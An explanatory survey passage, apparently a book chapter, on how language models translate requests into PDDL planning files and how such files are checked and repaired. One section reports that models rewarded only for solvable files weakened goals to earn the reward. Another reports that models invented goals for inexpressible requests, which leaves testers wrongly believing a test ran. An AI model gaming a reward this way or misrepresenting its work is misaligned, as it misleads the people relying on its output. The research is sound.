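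The goal should leave out facts that are true in only some of the states that satisfy it. The goal of the five-block task implies that the arm is empty, because every block either stands on another or has one on top of it. It does not imply that b2 is on the table, since b2's tower may stand on the other one. Adding (on-table b2) to the goal would make the task stricter.

Finally, the algorithm looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical. Matching a with x, b with y and c with z does this, so the files are equivalent.

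The same matching has to work for both the start and the goal. Suppose the generated goal had been the reverse tower, with z on y and y on x. The starts would still match if a were paired with x, and the goals would match if a were paired with z. But no single matching would fit both, because the block that begins on top would end at the bottom instead of on top. If the user had asked only for a tower of three blocks, either tower would satisfy the request, so for such requests the algorithm compares the starts and the goals separately.

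Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm accepts two files exactly when they describe equivalent tasks. It takes about 12 milliseconds per pair on a laptop. However, someone has to write separate rules for each domain for filling in goals, and Planetarium has them for only three. The algorithm also needs a reference file, so it can grade a translator on a benchmark but cannot check the translation of a new request.

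### How GPT-4o's files failed

Planetarium contains 145,918 descriptions with matching problem files, from Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified version of Floortile. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise them, for example by asking to turn each stack of blocks upside down. GPT-4o received a description and the domain file, but no worked example. Of the files it wrote, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% had a solution, and 24.8% were correct. Checking only whether a planner could solve each file would therefore have accepted nearly three wrong files for every correct one.

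The figure understates how well GPT-4o understood the tasks. Many failures came from declaring object types. PDDL allows a file to declare that b1 is a block and r1 a room, but the Blocksworld and Gripper domain files in Planetarium do not use types. The models added them anyway, probably because they had seen versions of these domains with types in their training data. A file with unwanted types does not match the domain file in the prompt, but it may still have the right blocks in the right places. When Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, the models' scores rose considerably.

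Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, tested 20 models on 13,203 of the same pairs. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote an equivalent file for about 32% of them. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of files that parsed but was among the worst at writing equivalent ones, so the parsing rate was not a good guide to which model to use.

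These results are outdated. Rosa and colleagues gave later models 60 Planetarium tasks, again without a worked example. On completed tasks, 93.2% of GPT-5.5's first drafts and 96.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the reference.

### Accepted files and matching files

Outside a benchmark, a system has no reference file, so it needs another way to decide whether to use the file it has. Rosa and colleagues built such a system and then checked its decisions against reference files.

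Their pipeline starts with an English description and a human-written domain file. A language model writes the problem file, which the pipeline accepts only if it passes every check. First, a parser reads the file. A second program then checks that every object is declared, that the domain file contains every kind of fact used, and that each fact has the right number and types of objects. Next, a planner looks for a plan, which VAL validates. Finally, a language model acting as a critic compares the file with the description.

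If a check fails, the model receives its draft and the errors, with an instruction to change as little as possible. It has three attempts in total, but the loop stops early if a new draft is identical to the previous one. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini was both writer and critic. Each run had 60 tasks, with or without one worked example from the same domain.

The researchers then compared the final files with the references. They used Planetarium's equivalence test in the three domains it supports. In every domain, they also used a stricter structural test, which allows different names and ordering but does not fill in implied facts. The objects, starting facts, goal facts and any quantity to minimise must all match.

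The tasks came from Planetarium, AutoPlanBench and a set written in PDDL 2.1. AutoPlanBench uses templates to generate descriptions from PDDL files, and PDDL 2.1 extends PDDL with durations and numbers.

| Tasks (GPT-4.1-mini) | Worked example | Accepted | Structural match | Accepted, no match | Match, not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | no | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Planetarium | yes | 58.3% | 41.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
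| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | no | 77.2% | 84.2% | 12.3% | 19.3% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | yes | 75.0% | 71.4% | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | no | 41.7% | 56.7% | 3.3% | 18.3% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | yes | 48.3% | 65.0% | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| PDDL 2.1 | no | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| PDDL 2.1 | yes | 73.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% | 0% |

With a worked example, the pipeline accepted 35 of 60 files on Planetarium, but only 25 matched the reference. For the temporal and numeric tasks, it accepted 44 files, four of which matched.

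Worked examples helped most where a domain's conventions were hard to guess, as was also true for LLM+P. The pipeline accepted none of Planetarium's Gripper tasks without an example and half of them with one. Without an example, the critic objected most often to facts about where each ball was, which balls the robot was carrying and which grippers were free. AutoPlanBench also has Gripper tasks, and the pipeline accepted 84% of those files even without an example, so the cause was the way Planetarium describes the tasks rather than the domain itself.

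Rosa and colleagues sort the errors into four groups. In many files, the starting state had a missing or wrong fact. Others looked plausible and had a valid plan but differed from the reference in content. A third group represented a similar task with different objects, facts or quantities. In PDDL 2.1, a fourth group left out the quantity to minimise or some of the starting numbers.

Repair made some files worse. Without an example, 40 first drafts in the three other AutoPlanBench domains matched the reference but only 34 final files did, while the number of accepted files rose from 24 to 25. With an example, matches fell from 43 to 39 and the number of accepted files did not change. This probably happened because the pipeline rejected correct files and the model then changed them.

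### When a mismatch is harmless

A file that fails the structural test may still describe the right task. The three-block example above would fail the test, because one goal has two facts and the other has five. The share of the gap in the table that is real error therefore varies from row to row.

On Planetarium with a worked example, GPT-4.1-mini's files scored 41.7% on both the structural test and the equivalence test, so every file that failed the stricter test also failed the more lenient one. The 12 accepted files that did not match the reference all described a different task.

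Stronger models differed from the references mainly in style:

| | Worked example | Accepted | Equivalent | Structural match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, GPT-5.5 | no | 100% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| Planetarium, GPT-5.5 | yes | 98.3% | 98.3% | 91.4% |
| Planetarium, Opus 4.7 | no | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| Planetarium, Opus 4.7 | yes | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| PDDL 2.1, GPT-5.5 | no | 98.3% | – | 6.7% |
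| PDDL 2.1, GPT-5.5 | yes | 96.7% | – | 13.3% |
| PDDL 2.1, Opus 4.7 | no | 93.3% | – | 25.0% |
| PDDL 2.1, Opus 4.7 | yes | 100% | – | 21.7% |

Without an example, nearly a quarter of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files failed the structural test, though all of these were equivalent to the reference. A worked example removed most of these differences, presumably by showing the model how the benchmark's files are usually written. In the three other AutoPlanBench domains, an example raised GPT-5.5's structural matches from 66.7% to 98.3%, but Opus 4.7's only from 61.0% to 66.7%.

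The PDDL 2.1 rows are much harder to interpret because no equivalence test exists for these domains. The pipeline accepted nearly every file from both models, but at most a quarter matched, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. A match requires every starting number and the exact expression to minimise, so a file may fail to match because of a harmless difference. It may also fail because of a serious one, such as omitting the quantity to minimise, which still leaves the file with valid plans.

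Another approach is to judge a file by the plan it produces instead of by its text. For PDDLCoder, Laule and colleagues used descriptions that deliberately leave out the names of facts, so many different files can be right. They therefore don't claim that files are equivalent, and judge each one only by whether its plan works in their separate environment. This avoids penalizing a file for its style, but one working plan is weaker evidence than equivalence. The plan could work by luck, or the file could be stricter than the request and rule out better plans. For future work, Rosa and colleagues suggest checking whether plans for the generated file also solve the reference file, and vice versa.

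### A language model as the judge of faithfulness

Of the pipeline's checks, only the critic compares the file with the description, so the pipeline depends on it to detect unfaithful translations. To audit the critic, Rosa and colleagues chose 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's files, of several kinds, and judged by hand whether each was faithful to the description, regardless of whether it matched the reference.

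| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with the human judgement in 13 of 24 cases, about the rate expected by chance. It rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. Its approval was weak evidence that a file was faithful, since 75% of the files it accepted were faithful, compared with 67% of those it rejected. The sample is small, but a useful critic would have done noticeably better even on 24 files.

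In one of the wrong acceptances, the task described was for a rover on another planet to collect a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. The file contained the sampling goal and a recharge counter set to zero, but no instruction to minimise the counter. A planner could therefore return a plan with ten recharges, and VAL would accept it.

One of the wrong rejections came from a warehouse task in which a crate was both "clear" and on top of another crate. The critic treated this as a contradiction, but in that domain, as in Blocksworld, "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate. The critic was instructed to accept a file that passed the automatic checks unless it could point to a concrete conflict with the description. That instruction didn't prevent the error because the critic misunderstood the word.

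As critics, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 rejected almost no files, mostly because the files were better. But in the run without an example, GPT-5.5 accepted all 59 of its own Planetarium files, including four that were not equivalent to the reference. The researchers did not repeat the audit with these stronger models, so it is unknown how well the models distinguish good files from bad ones.

### What planner feedback repairs

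A planner's error messages are more dependable than a critic's, and many systems use them to repair files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Logistics. A file has the right package, truck, starting place and destination, but doesn't state that a road connects two of the places. The file parses, but no plan exists because the truck can't move. The planner's report leads the model to the missing road, and adding that one fact makes the task solvable.

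The loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan. If the description mentions a direct road and a detour, and the file lacks both, restoring the detour is enough to end the repair. The planner then routes the truck along the detour, and no program reports an error.

Jiang and colleagues trained small models on pairs of descriptions and files from 13 domains, then added as many as five rounds of feedback. They measured how many files parsed, how many of those a planner could solve, how much the facts in each file overlapped with those in the reference, and how often the file and its reference led to similar plans.

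| | Parsed | Solved | Overlap of facts | Similar plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 76.3% | 9.7% | 52.9% | 10.9% |
| after training | 85.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| with planner feedback as well | 84.9% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 69.9% | 37.5% | 39.9% | 38.3% |
| after training | 66.9% | 29.7% | 29.2% | 30.5% |
| with planner feedback as well | 79.0% | 37.6% | 31.5% | 38.4% |

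For Llama, training produced nearly all of the improvement, and feedback added about one point. Training made GPT-OSS-20B worse. Feedback then brought its share of solved files back to where it had started, but did little to make their contents more accurate. The overlap of facts rose only from 29.2% to 31.5%, well below the untrained model's 39.9%.

The danger grows when models are trained for solvability. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had models write both the domain and problem files for tasks from four domains, then checked the solved versions against the original tasks.

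| | Solved | Solved and faithful | Unfaithful share of solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Trained on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained as writer, judge and editor | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

A model rewarded only for writing solvable files wrote more of them than LLM+P did, but fewer faithful ones. The most common fault in its unfaithful files was a weakened goal (38%), as one would expect when an easier task earns the same reward.

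The third row comes from training one model as a writer that drafts the files, a judge that predicts whether the solver will succeed, and an editor that repairs failures. Removing the judge raised the unfaithful share from 6.4% to 33.3%. It is not obvious why the judge helps so much, since it was trained only on the solver's results, without human labels. Zhang, Mao and colleagues suggest that it learned to recognise well-built files, and it gave higher scores to faithful files than to solvable but unfaithful ones.

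Feedback used only for repair is less harmful than feedback used as a reward. In the same study, letting an untrained Qwen 2.5 7B revise its files after solver errors raised the share of files that were solved from 34.8% to 49.8% and the share that were faithful from 27.1% to 37.5%. About a quarter of the solved files were still unfaithful after revision, a slightly larger share than before.

### Goals from game testers

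A language model often does not have to write the whole problem file. For example, a company that tests video games can read the objects and the starting state directly from the game, so the model only has to translate the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) studied this case in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, using 90 goals written by colleagues, most of whom had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files.

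Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct answer was to say so. These included "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" and eliminating two bots within ten seconds. The expressible goals included "Restore the player's health to maximum" and a parking task for a dozen cars.

All six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were right in 92% to 96% of cases. Their most common mistake was writing a goal for a request that the domain could not express, which each model did for two to four of the 45 such requests. This mistake is the most worrying because the planner then solves a different goal and the tester believes that the test has run. Each model refused an expressible goal at most three times. Judging from the totals, each model gave an expressible goal the wrong meaning no more than once or twice.

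Two changes to the prompt had a large effect. The models invented goals for many inexpressible requests until Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might not be expressible. Another version of the prompt included the full problem file, and accuracy fell when that file was long, so the final prompt lists only the objects and their types.

The models scored high partly because they had to write so little. A starting state may contain dozens of facts, and Rosa and colleagues found that one missing fact can ruin the file. Where a game, a database or a robot's sensors can supply the starting facts, a system should take them from there.

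### Scheduling tasks in two formal languages

The formal language also affects how much a model has to write and how many parts of that text must be consistent. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared PDDL 2.1 with a simple format for CP-SAT, a constraint solver that is good at scheduling. They wrote 600 tasks with 5 to 100 steps each. Every step has a duration, and some steps must wait for others, but steps can otherwise run at the same time. The aim is to finish as early as possible.

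In the constraint format, "step 2 comes before step 4" is a single entry that names the two steps. In PDDL 2.1, the same rule needs a fact stating that step 2 is complete, an effect of step 2 that makes this fact true, and a precondition of step 4 that requires it. The goal must also include the completion of every step. If any of these parts is missing or inconsistent, the solver may still return a plan, but for a different task.

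| Average of four models | Direct planning | PDDL 2.1 | Constraint format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right finishing time | 40.8% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Right plan and finishing time | 39.3% | 5.2% | 94.2% |
| Ordering rules preserved | 61.1% | 10.4% | 99.2% |
| All durations right | 61.3% | 24.2% | 99.8% |

A cake recipe with five steps shows a typical error. Sifting (3 minutes) comes before whisking (5 minutes), which comes before mixing and baking (45 minutes). Preheating the oven (15 minutes) comes before greasing the pans (2 minutes). The description does not link the two chains, so they can run in parallel, and the shortest schedule takes 53 minutes. GPT-5-mini's PDDL file added a requirement that the oven and the pans be ready before baking. The task did not include this requirement, although it is sensible in a kitchen. It raised the shortest schedule to 62 minutes. The same model's version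 in the constraint format gave 53 minutes.

The figures for PDDL 2.1 probably exaggerate its failure. Files that had really lost 90% of their ordering rules would rarely produce the right finishing time, yet 45% of the files did. In one example that the paper classes as an incomplete goal, the file does require all five steps, but under a different fact name. Some of these mismatches may be differences in style, as with the structural test above. A fairer comparison comes from 140 kitchen tasks in which a simulator ran the plans. The constraint format succeeded in 98.8% of cases, PDDL 2.1 in 51.1% and direct planning in 39.8%.

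The researchers wanted to find out whether the models had misunderstood the tasks or just failed to write them in PDDL, so they had the models first produce a plain list of steps, durations and ordering rules. A program then converted the list into either format.

| Right plan and finishing time | PDDL 2.1 | Constraint format |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the format directly | 0.1% | 83.4% |
| Model writes a plain list, program converts it | 79.3% | 92.8% |
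| Program converts the correct list | 83.9% | 100% |

The models had understood most of the tasks. About four fifths of the loss in PDDL 2.1 came from writing the format, which a short program could do for them. Of the remaining 21 percentage points, about 16 came from the conversion and the temporal planner, which lost that much even when given a correct list.

PDDL is still the better choice for many tasks, such as Blocksworld, where the planner has to discover which actions to take and how many. A constraint solver suits these scheduling tasks because the steps are given and only their timing is open. The plain list may be the more useful lesson, since the model can write something short and a program can turn it into PDDL.

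Rewriting less also helped when circumstances changed during execution, such as when a new order arrived in the kitchen. The constraint format's success rate fell to 46.1% when the models rewrote the whole specification after each event, but was 84.5% when they updated only the constraints that the event had changed.

### Requests with more than one reading

Stronger models have nearly eliminated some kinds of error. PDDL files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 almost always parse, use the domain's vocabulary and include the starting facts that the description lists. But the descriptions in most of these tests are unusually complete, because researchers wrote them, or generated them from templates, with a PDDL file in mind. Rosa and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

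Real requests leave things out. "Stack the blocks in order from b1 to b5" could mean that b1 goes at the bottom or at the top. Either reading gives a file that parses, has a solution and fits the wording, but only one is what the user meant. A better model may guess the usual meaning more often, but the request does not contain the answer. One of the game testers' goals was to build an army of five tanks, but the game had several kinds of tank. The goal was deliberately ambiguous and labelled inexpressible, so a model that picked one kind of tank got it wrong. *Distill* (2026), a study of how people give commands to robots, makes a similar point about preferences. If a user cares which tool the robot uses but doesn't mention it, the planner cannot take that preference into account.

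The remedy is to ask the user, and the possible files can help find the right question. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a system that does this for signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about timing. When a requirement is ambiguous, the system writes several formal versions and translates each back into English. A language model compares the translations with the original and turns the differences into a question for the user. In the blocks example, the question would be whether b1 should be at the bottom or the top, which the user can answer without knowing PDDL.

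Language models do not reliably ask the questions they have thought of. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports on agents that turn questions about data into database queries. Their instructions were to explore the database, write a ranked list of questions for the user and ask them before producing the query. The agents chose good questions but consistently asked fewer than they had planned. They often wrote the query after a few answers, without having decided that the remaining questions no longer mattered. A planning system could guard against this by keeping the list in a controller outside the language model, which would not pass the problem file to the planner while any question was open.

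## Errors in the description of actions, and their repair

Most of the translation tests above gave the language model a correct domain file. When a model has to write that file as well, its mistakes do more damage, because an error in a domain file affects every task that uses the faulty action, while an error in a problem file spoils only one task. If a model gets 5% of problem files wrong, a user with 100 tasks can expect about five bad ones, but an error in the single domain file may make all 100 tasks fail in the same way.

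There may also be no reference file to compare the generated one with, because a team usually asks a language model for a domain file when nobody has written one for its warehouse or set of tools. In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) surveyed nearly 80 works and judged domain files inherently harder to generate than problem files. About 30 of the works dealt only with problem files, and about 15 only with domain files.

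### Lenient errors and strict errors

As with the deleted precondition and the missing fact earlier, an error can make the check too lenient or too strict:

| Error in the domain file | Example | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The robot can pick up a box that has another box on it | Too lenient |
| Surplus precondition | The robot must hold a key to open an unlocked door | Too strict |
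| Missing added fact | Opening a door does not make it open | Too strict |
| Missing deleted fact | The robot can still pick up a potato after mashing it | Too lenient |
| Two predicates for one idea | Both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" | Either or both |
| Too little detail | The robot can open a door from any room | Usually too lenient |
| Too much detail | Reaching, gripping and lifting are separate actions, but plans just use "pick up" | Usually too strict |

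A predicate is a kind of fact, such as "on" or "clear". A planning model that uses two predicates for one idea can allow invalid actions and also block valid ones. Suppose a robot paints floor tiles and must not drive over wet paint. Painting a tile deletes (tile-clear), but moving onto a tile requires (tile-free), so the robot can drive over the paint. Moving onto a tile also deletes (tile-free), but moving off it adds (tile-clear), so the robot can never return to a tile it has left.

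Some extra preconditions are harmless. If an action already requires the robot to be holding an object, also requiring that the object can be picked up changes nothing.

### One action at a time

In 2023, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues, in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write domain files with 41 actions in total. Of these, 22 were for a one-armed household robot, 13 for Tyreworld and 6 for Logistics. The procedure had six steps:

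1. The prompt describes the domain and one action. It also contains one or two example actions from Blocksworld and a list of the predicates defined so far, which starts empty.
2. GPT-4 writes the action's parameters, preconditions and effects. If it needs a new predicate, it adds one to the list with a description in English.
3. After the last action, the whole process runs again with the full list. On the first pass, GPT-4 may overlook that a cupboard can be closed, because the predicate for this appears only when it reaches the action of opening furniture.
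4. VAL checks the syntax, and GPT-4 corrects the errors it reports.
5. GPT-4 translates the file into English. People point out factual errors in ordinary words, such as a missing effect of mashing food, and GPT-4 changes the PDDL.
6. Planning starts.

Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's drafts, which contained over 400 parameters and facts. Of these errors, 53 were in the household domain, 4 in Tyreworld and 2 in Logistics. Tyreworld and Logistics are old competition domains, and Tantakoun and colleagues cite later work that found the test domains had probably leaked into models' training data. The household figure is therefore the better guide to the errors to expect in a new domain, although the count includes some harmless redundancies.

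Only 3 of the 59 errors were syntax errors. In the action for picking an object up from furniture, GPT-4 did not account for the possibility that something was stacked on the object, although the list of predicates already included one for this. In the action for mashing food in a blender, it both added and deleted the fact that the food was in a container. PDDL adds facts after deleting them, so the fact stays true.

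GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors and could not correct them all. Guan and colleagues then used the corrected files on 27 household and 21 Logistics tasks, with the starting facts supplied:

| | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with up to eight rounds of VAL's feedback | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

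Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. Its plans sometimes included odd actions that the domain file allowed, such as leaving a knife on a toaster. GPT-4's own plans rarely included such actions, and they also followed ordering instructions that the domain file had no predicates to express.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could apply corrections, but the corrections came from experts who could read the PDDL. The study did not test whether someone without that training would notice a missing precondition in the English version.

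### What each kind of feedback can reveal

Later systems try to replace the expert with feedback from programs, other language models or the environment. Each source can reveal only some errors:

| Source | Can reveal | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Undeclared types, wrong number of arguments | Errors of meaning |
| Planner that finds no plan | Strict errors that make the test task unsolvable | Lenient errors |
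| Plans known to work | Strict errors in the actions they use | Lenient errors |
| Plans known to fail | Lenient errors that let those plans pass | Strict errors |
| Person reading the file in English | Both kinds | Whatever the reader overlooks |
| Second language model reading a plan | Lenient errors that the plan relies on | Rules the model does not know |
| Execution in the environment | Lenient errors that the plan relies on | Errors in actions that never run |

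The parser is the least useful of these for a capable model, since it would have caught only 5% of GPT-4's errors. But writing files that parse can be the main obstacle for weaker models. When Laule and colleagues ran PDDLCoder with Llama 4 Scout, 99 of 106 tasks ended without files that parsed. The weakest models often repeated the same invalid edit until they ran out of steps.

### Repair from planner failures

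*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-DMGR, a system that uses planner failures. The system first extracts simple relations, such as "robot, at, room", from the English description and adds dictionary information about the words. A language model then writes the actions one by one. After each action, a program checks the syntax, and a language model looks for duplicate predicates and arguments in the wrong order. Each action can go through three rounds of these checks.

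When the file is complete, two planners try to solve one sample task. If both fail, a separate language-model agent studies each planner's report, the two agents debate the causes, and a third agent turns the result into instructions for another draft. The process ends when either planner finds a plan, or after three rounds.

The researchers then left the domain file unchanged and tried it on ten new tasks. They did this for ten domains, with three runs in each.

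| Test tasks solved | DeepSeek v4 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, no repair | 53% | 71% |
| Best prompting method | 89% | 86% |
| P&D-Tree, an earlier system that uses the correct domain file for feedback | 88% | 79% |
| LLM-DMGR without the planner stage | 90% | 90% |
| LLM-DMGR | 95% | 93% |

Most of the advantage over the prompting methods came from Barman, the domain with the most preconditions and effects. LLM-DMGR solved 47% of the Barman tasks with DeepSeek and 33% with GPT-5-mini, while no competing method solved any.

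However, a task counts as solved when a planner finds a plan under the generated file, so errors that make the file too lenient can raise the score. To measure the files more directly, Liu, Kong and colleagues matched their contents by meaning with those of the original files. On average, LLM-DMGR recovered 98% to 99% of the preconditions and 97% of the effects. In the Movie domain, the files contained only 85% of the effects, but the planner still found plans for every test task, so the solving rate did not reveal the omissions.

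### Plans that should work and plans that should fail

A better test uses plans in both directions. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, take a set of plans *P* that are valid in a reference file and a set *P′* that a planner finds with the generated file. They then check each set against the other file:

score = ½ × (share of *P* valid in the generated file + share of *P′* valid in the reference file)

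A file that is too strict rejects some correct plans, which lowers the first share, while one that is too lenient allows some invalid plans, which lowers the second. For example, if a Blocksworld file omits the precondition of *stack* that the target block is clear, every correct plan still passes, so the first share is 100%. If 40 of 100 plans found with that file violate the missing precondition, the second share is 60% and the score, which is the average of the two, is 80%.

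The system repairs files using two kinds of feedback, neither of which shows the model the reference file. The first reports when a plan known to work fails under the generated file, which reveals strict errors. The second uses landmarks. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must occur in every valid plan. In the five-block task, the arm must put b4 on the table, b3 or b5 before it can free b1, so these three actions form a landmark. The faulty *stack* allows a ten-action shortcut that puts b4 straight on b1, and the check reports that this plan contains none of the three actions.

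The researchers ran each method 20 times in each of eight domains, some of them new. With GPT-5-mini and one randomly chosen message at a time, the results were:

| Feedback | Average score | Perfect scores in 160 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17 |
| Plans known to work | 64% | 31 |
| Landmarks | 71% | 35 |
| Both | 67% | 32 |

Landmarks did best, perhaps because they can expose errors that make an action's description too lenient, which working plans cannot. Searching through several possible repairs raised the best average to only 72%. Even with feedback, fewer than a quarter of the files were perfect by this measure.

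Plans can also serve as tests for repairing an existing domain file. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) used 12 competition domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a given action.

In Blocksworld, two such plans are enough to identify the missing precondition of *stack*. The planner's twelve-action plan must work, and GPT-4's plan must fail at its eighth action, (stack b2 b5). Any precondition added to *stack* must therefore be true each time the planner's plan stacks a block, and false when GPT-4's plan reaches its eighth action. Among the facts about the two blocks and the arm, only (clear ?y) meets both conditions.

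Usually, several different repairs would pass all the tests. The symbolic method in the comparison chooses a smallest set of changes that passes every test, without considering what the names mean. Its repairs matched the real ones poorly, with an F1 score of 0.49. F1 combines the share of proposed changes that were right with the share of necessary changes that the method found. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 after seeing only the damaged file, because names such as "pick up" suggest what an action should require. But its repaired files passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain.

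The symbolic method produced files that passed every test but often changed the wrong thing, while GLM 5.2 usually found the right change but could not guarantee the result. The best score from a 2025 model was 0.53, so progress has been fast, although the models may have memorized some of these public domains during training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose having a language model rank the repairs that satisfy all the tests, but they have not yet built such a system.

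### A second language model as reader

Laule and colleagues removed parts of PDDLCoder, including the critic that reads its plans, to measure how much each contributed. They used DeepSeek v4 Flash throughout. The last column covers the ring-and-peg domain, where the robot cannot take a ring from underneath another.

| | Tasks solved, of 106 | Plans that failed in the environment | Ring-and-peg tasks solved |
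|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 9 | 93.3% |
| Without the critic | 73 | 28 | 40.0% |
| Without any feedback tools | 68 | 19 | 36.7% |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 60 | 25 | 46.7% |
| Planning directly in English | 79 | 27 | 96.7% |

Without the critic, the system did worse than the same model planning directly. Most of the additional failures were plans that the files allowed but the environment did not. On the Tower of Hanoi, success was 75% with the critic and 85% without it, but with one run per task, a difference that small could be chance.

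Letting the agent choose its next step also seems to help. The version with the same tools but a fixed order of steps solved 35 fewer tasks, and 19 of its tasks ended in files that did not parse. Earlier systems also repair files in fixed stages. The best of them in this test, NL2Plan, checks the plan only once.

### Repair after a failed step

The environment applies the real rules, so an action that fails there can expose an error that the planner and the language model did not detect. Gong, Zhu and colleagues use such failures in PDDLego+, a system for text games in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings (*Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, 2025).

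The language model writes a domain file and a problem file from what the agent has seen, with a nearby subgoal such as reaching the next room. If the planner finds no plan, the model revises the files. If the planner finds a plan but the game rejects an action, for example because a door is closed, the game returns to its earlier state and the model revises the files using the game's message. The model can retry up to five times for each error. After a success, the model adds the new observations and plans again.

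With o3-mini, PDDLego+ succeeded in 86% of 100 trials of a game about finding a coin and 38% of 100 household tasks. An earlier version without repair reached 49% and 3%, and o3-mini choosing actions directly reached 52% and 5%. PDDLego+ did best in six of the eight combinations of model and game.

An error in a domain file can go unnoticed through any number of successful runs if no plan depends on the faulty part. Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from successful runs of the coin game and reused them in new trials. Only three were complete. In five, the action for opening a door had no parameter for the agent's room, and in two, the action for moving lacked a condition about closed doors. The complete files led to success in 20 of 30 new trials, and the incomplete ones in 28 of 70.

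This form of repair also requires actions to fail, which is acceptable in a game that can be reset but not when a robot might break something. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared planning only from observed facts with guessing the missing ones. In the coin game, both approaches solved similar shares of the tasks, but guessing caused far more rejected actions. When the model had reliable statistics about the layout, guessing cut the number of model calls by around 40%. Huang and colleagues warn that a plan may succeed even though the PDDL behind it is wrong. They found no such case in 20 samples, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

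### When one model writes both the plan and the rules

If a language model writes both the plan and the domain file, the same mistake can appear in both. For example, the model may plan to move a ring that is stuck under another and also leave the rule against such moves out of the file. VAL then accepts the plan because the file lacks the rule that the plan breaks.

Suppose a model overlooks a rule 10% of the time when it plans and 10% of the time when it writes domain files. If these errors are independent, they coincide in 1% of cases. If the same misunderstanding causes both, they coincide in 10% of cases, and checking the plan against the domain file catches none of the planning errors.

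The ring-and-peg results suggest that a model's PDDL files can contain mistakes that its plans do not. DeepSeek solved 96.7% of these tasks when it planned in English, so it nearly always respected the rule about lower rings. Without the critic, however, its PDDL files led to success in only 40% of the tasks, because it often failed to write the rule as a precondition. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a model planning in English may never try the shortcuts that a planner finds when a precondition is missing. For the same reason, a file with a missing rule does less harm when it is only used to check plans from a model that follows the rule anyway.

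Defenders of generated domain files reply that a domain file needs writing only once, whereas each task needs a new plan. People can then inspect the file and test it on many tasks. Guan and colleagues add that inspecting actions is no harder than inspecting plans, since anyone who judges a plan has to keep the rules in mind anyway. Their 59 corrections applied to all 48 planning tasks and would have applied to any number of later ones.

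The evidence supports this reply only in part. LLM-DMGR reuses one domain file for many tasks, but PDDLCoder writes a new one for every task, which leaves no stable file for people to inspect or test over time. The inspection that worked in 2023 relied on experts. Testing on many tasks is good at catching errors that make a file too strict, because a good file should make those tasks solvable, but it misses errors that make a file too lenient, such as the missing effects in the Movie domain.

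To avoid this circularity, some of the tests must come from outside the language model, and these must include plans that should fail or actions that no plan can skip, called landmarks. People can write such tests without PDDL. A warehouse worker, for example, can state in ordinary words that every delivery has to include loading the parcel. Oswald and colleagues see this as a way to open the method to non-experts and plan to test it with them.

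## The explanations a planning model can give

A planning model that can check a plan can also help explain it. Someone who sees the planner's twelve-action plan for the five-block task might ask why the arm puts b4 on the table, why it doesn't put b2 on b5, why the task takes twelve actions, or why one more goal would make the task impossible. Researchers in explainable planning have developed a method for answering each of these questions. All the methods use the PDDL files, so an error in those files that causes a false acceptance can also cause a false explanation. If the domain file lacks the rule that a block can carry only one other block, no explanation based on that file will mention the rule.

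### Failure and purpose

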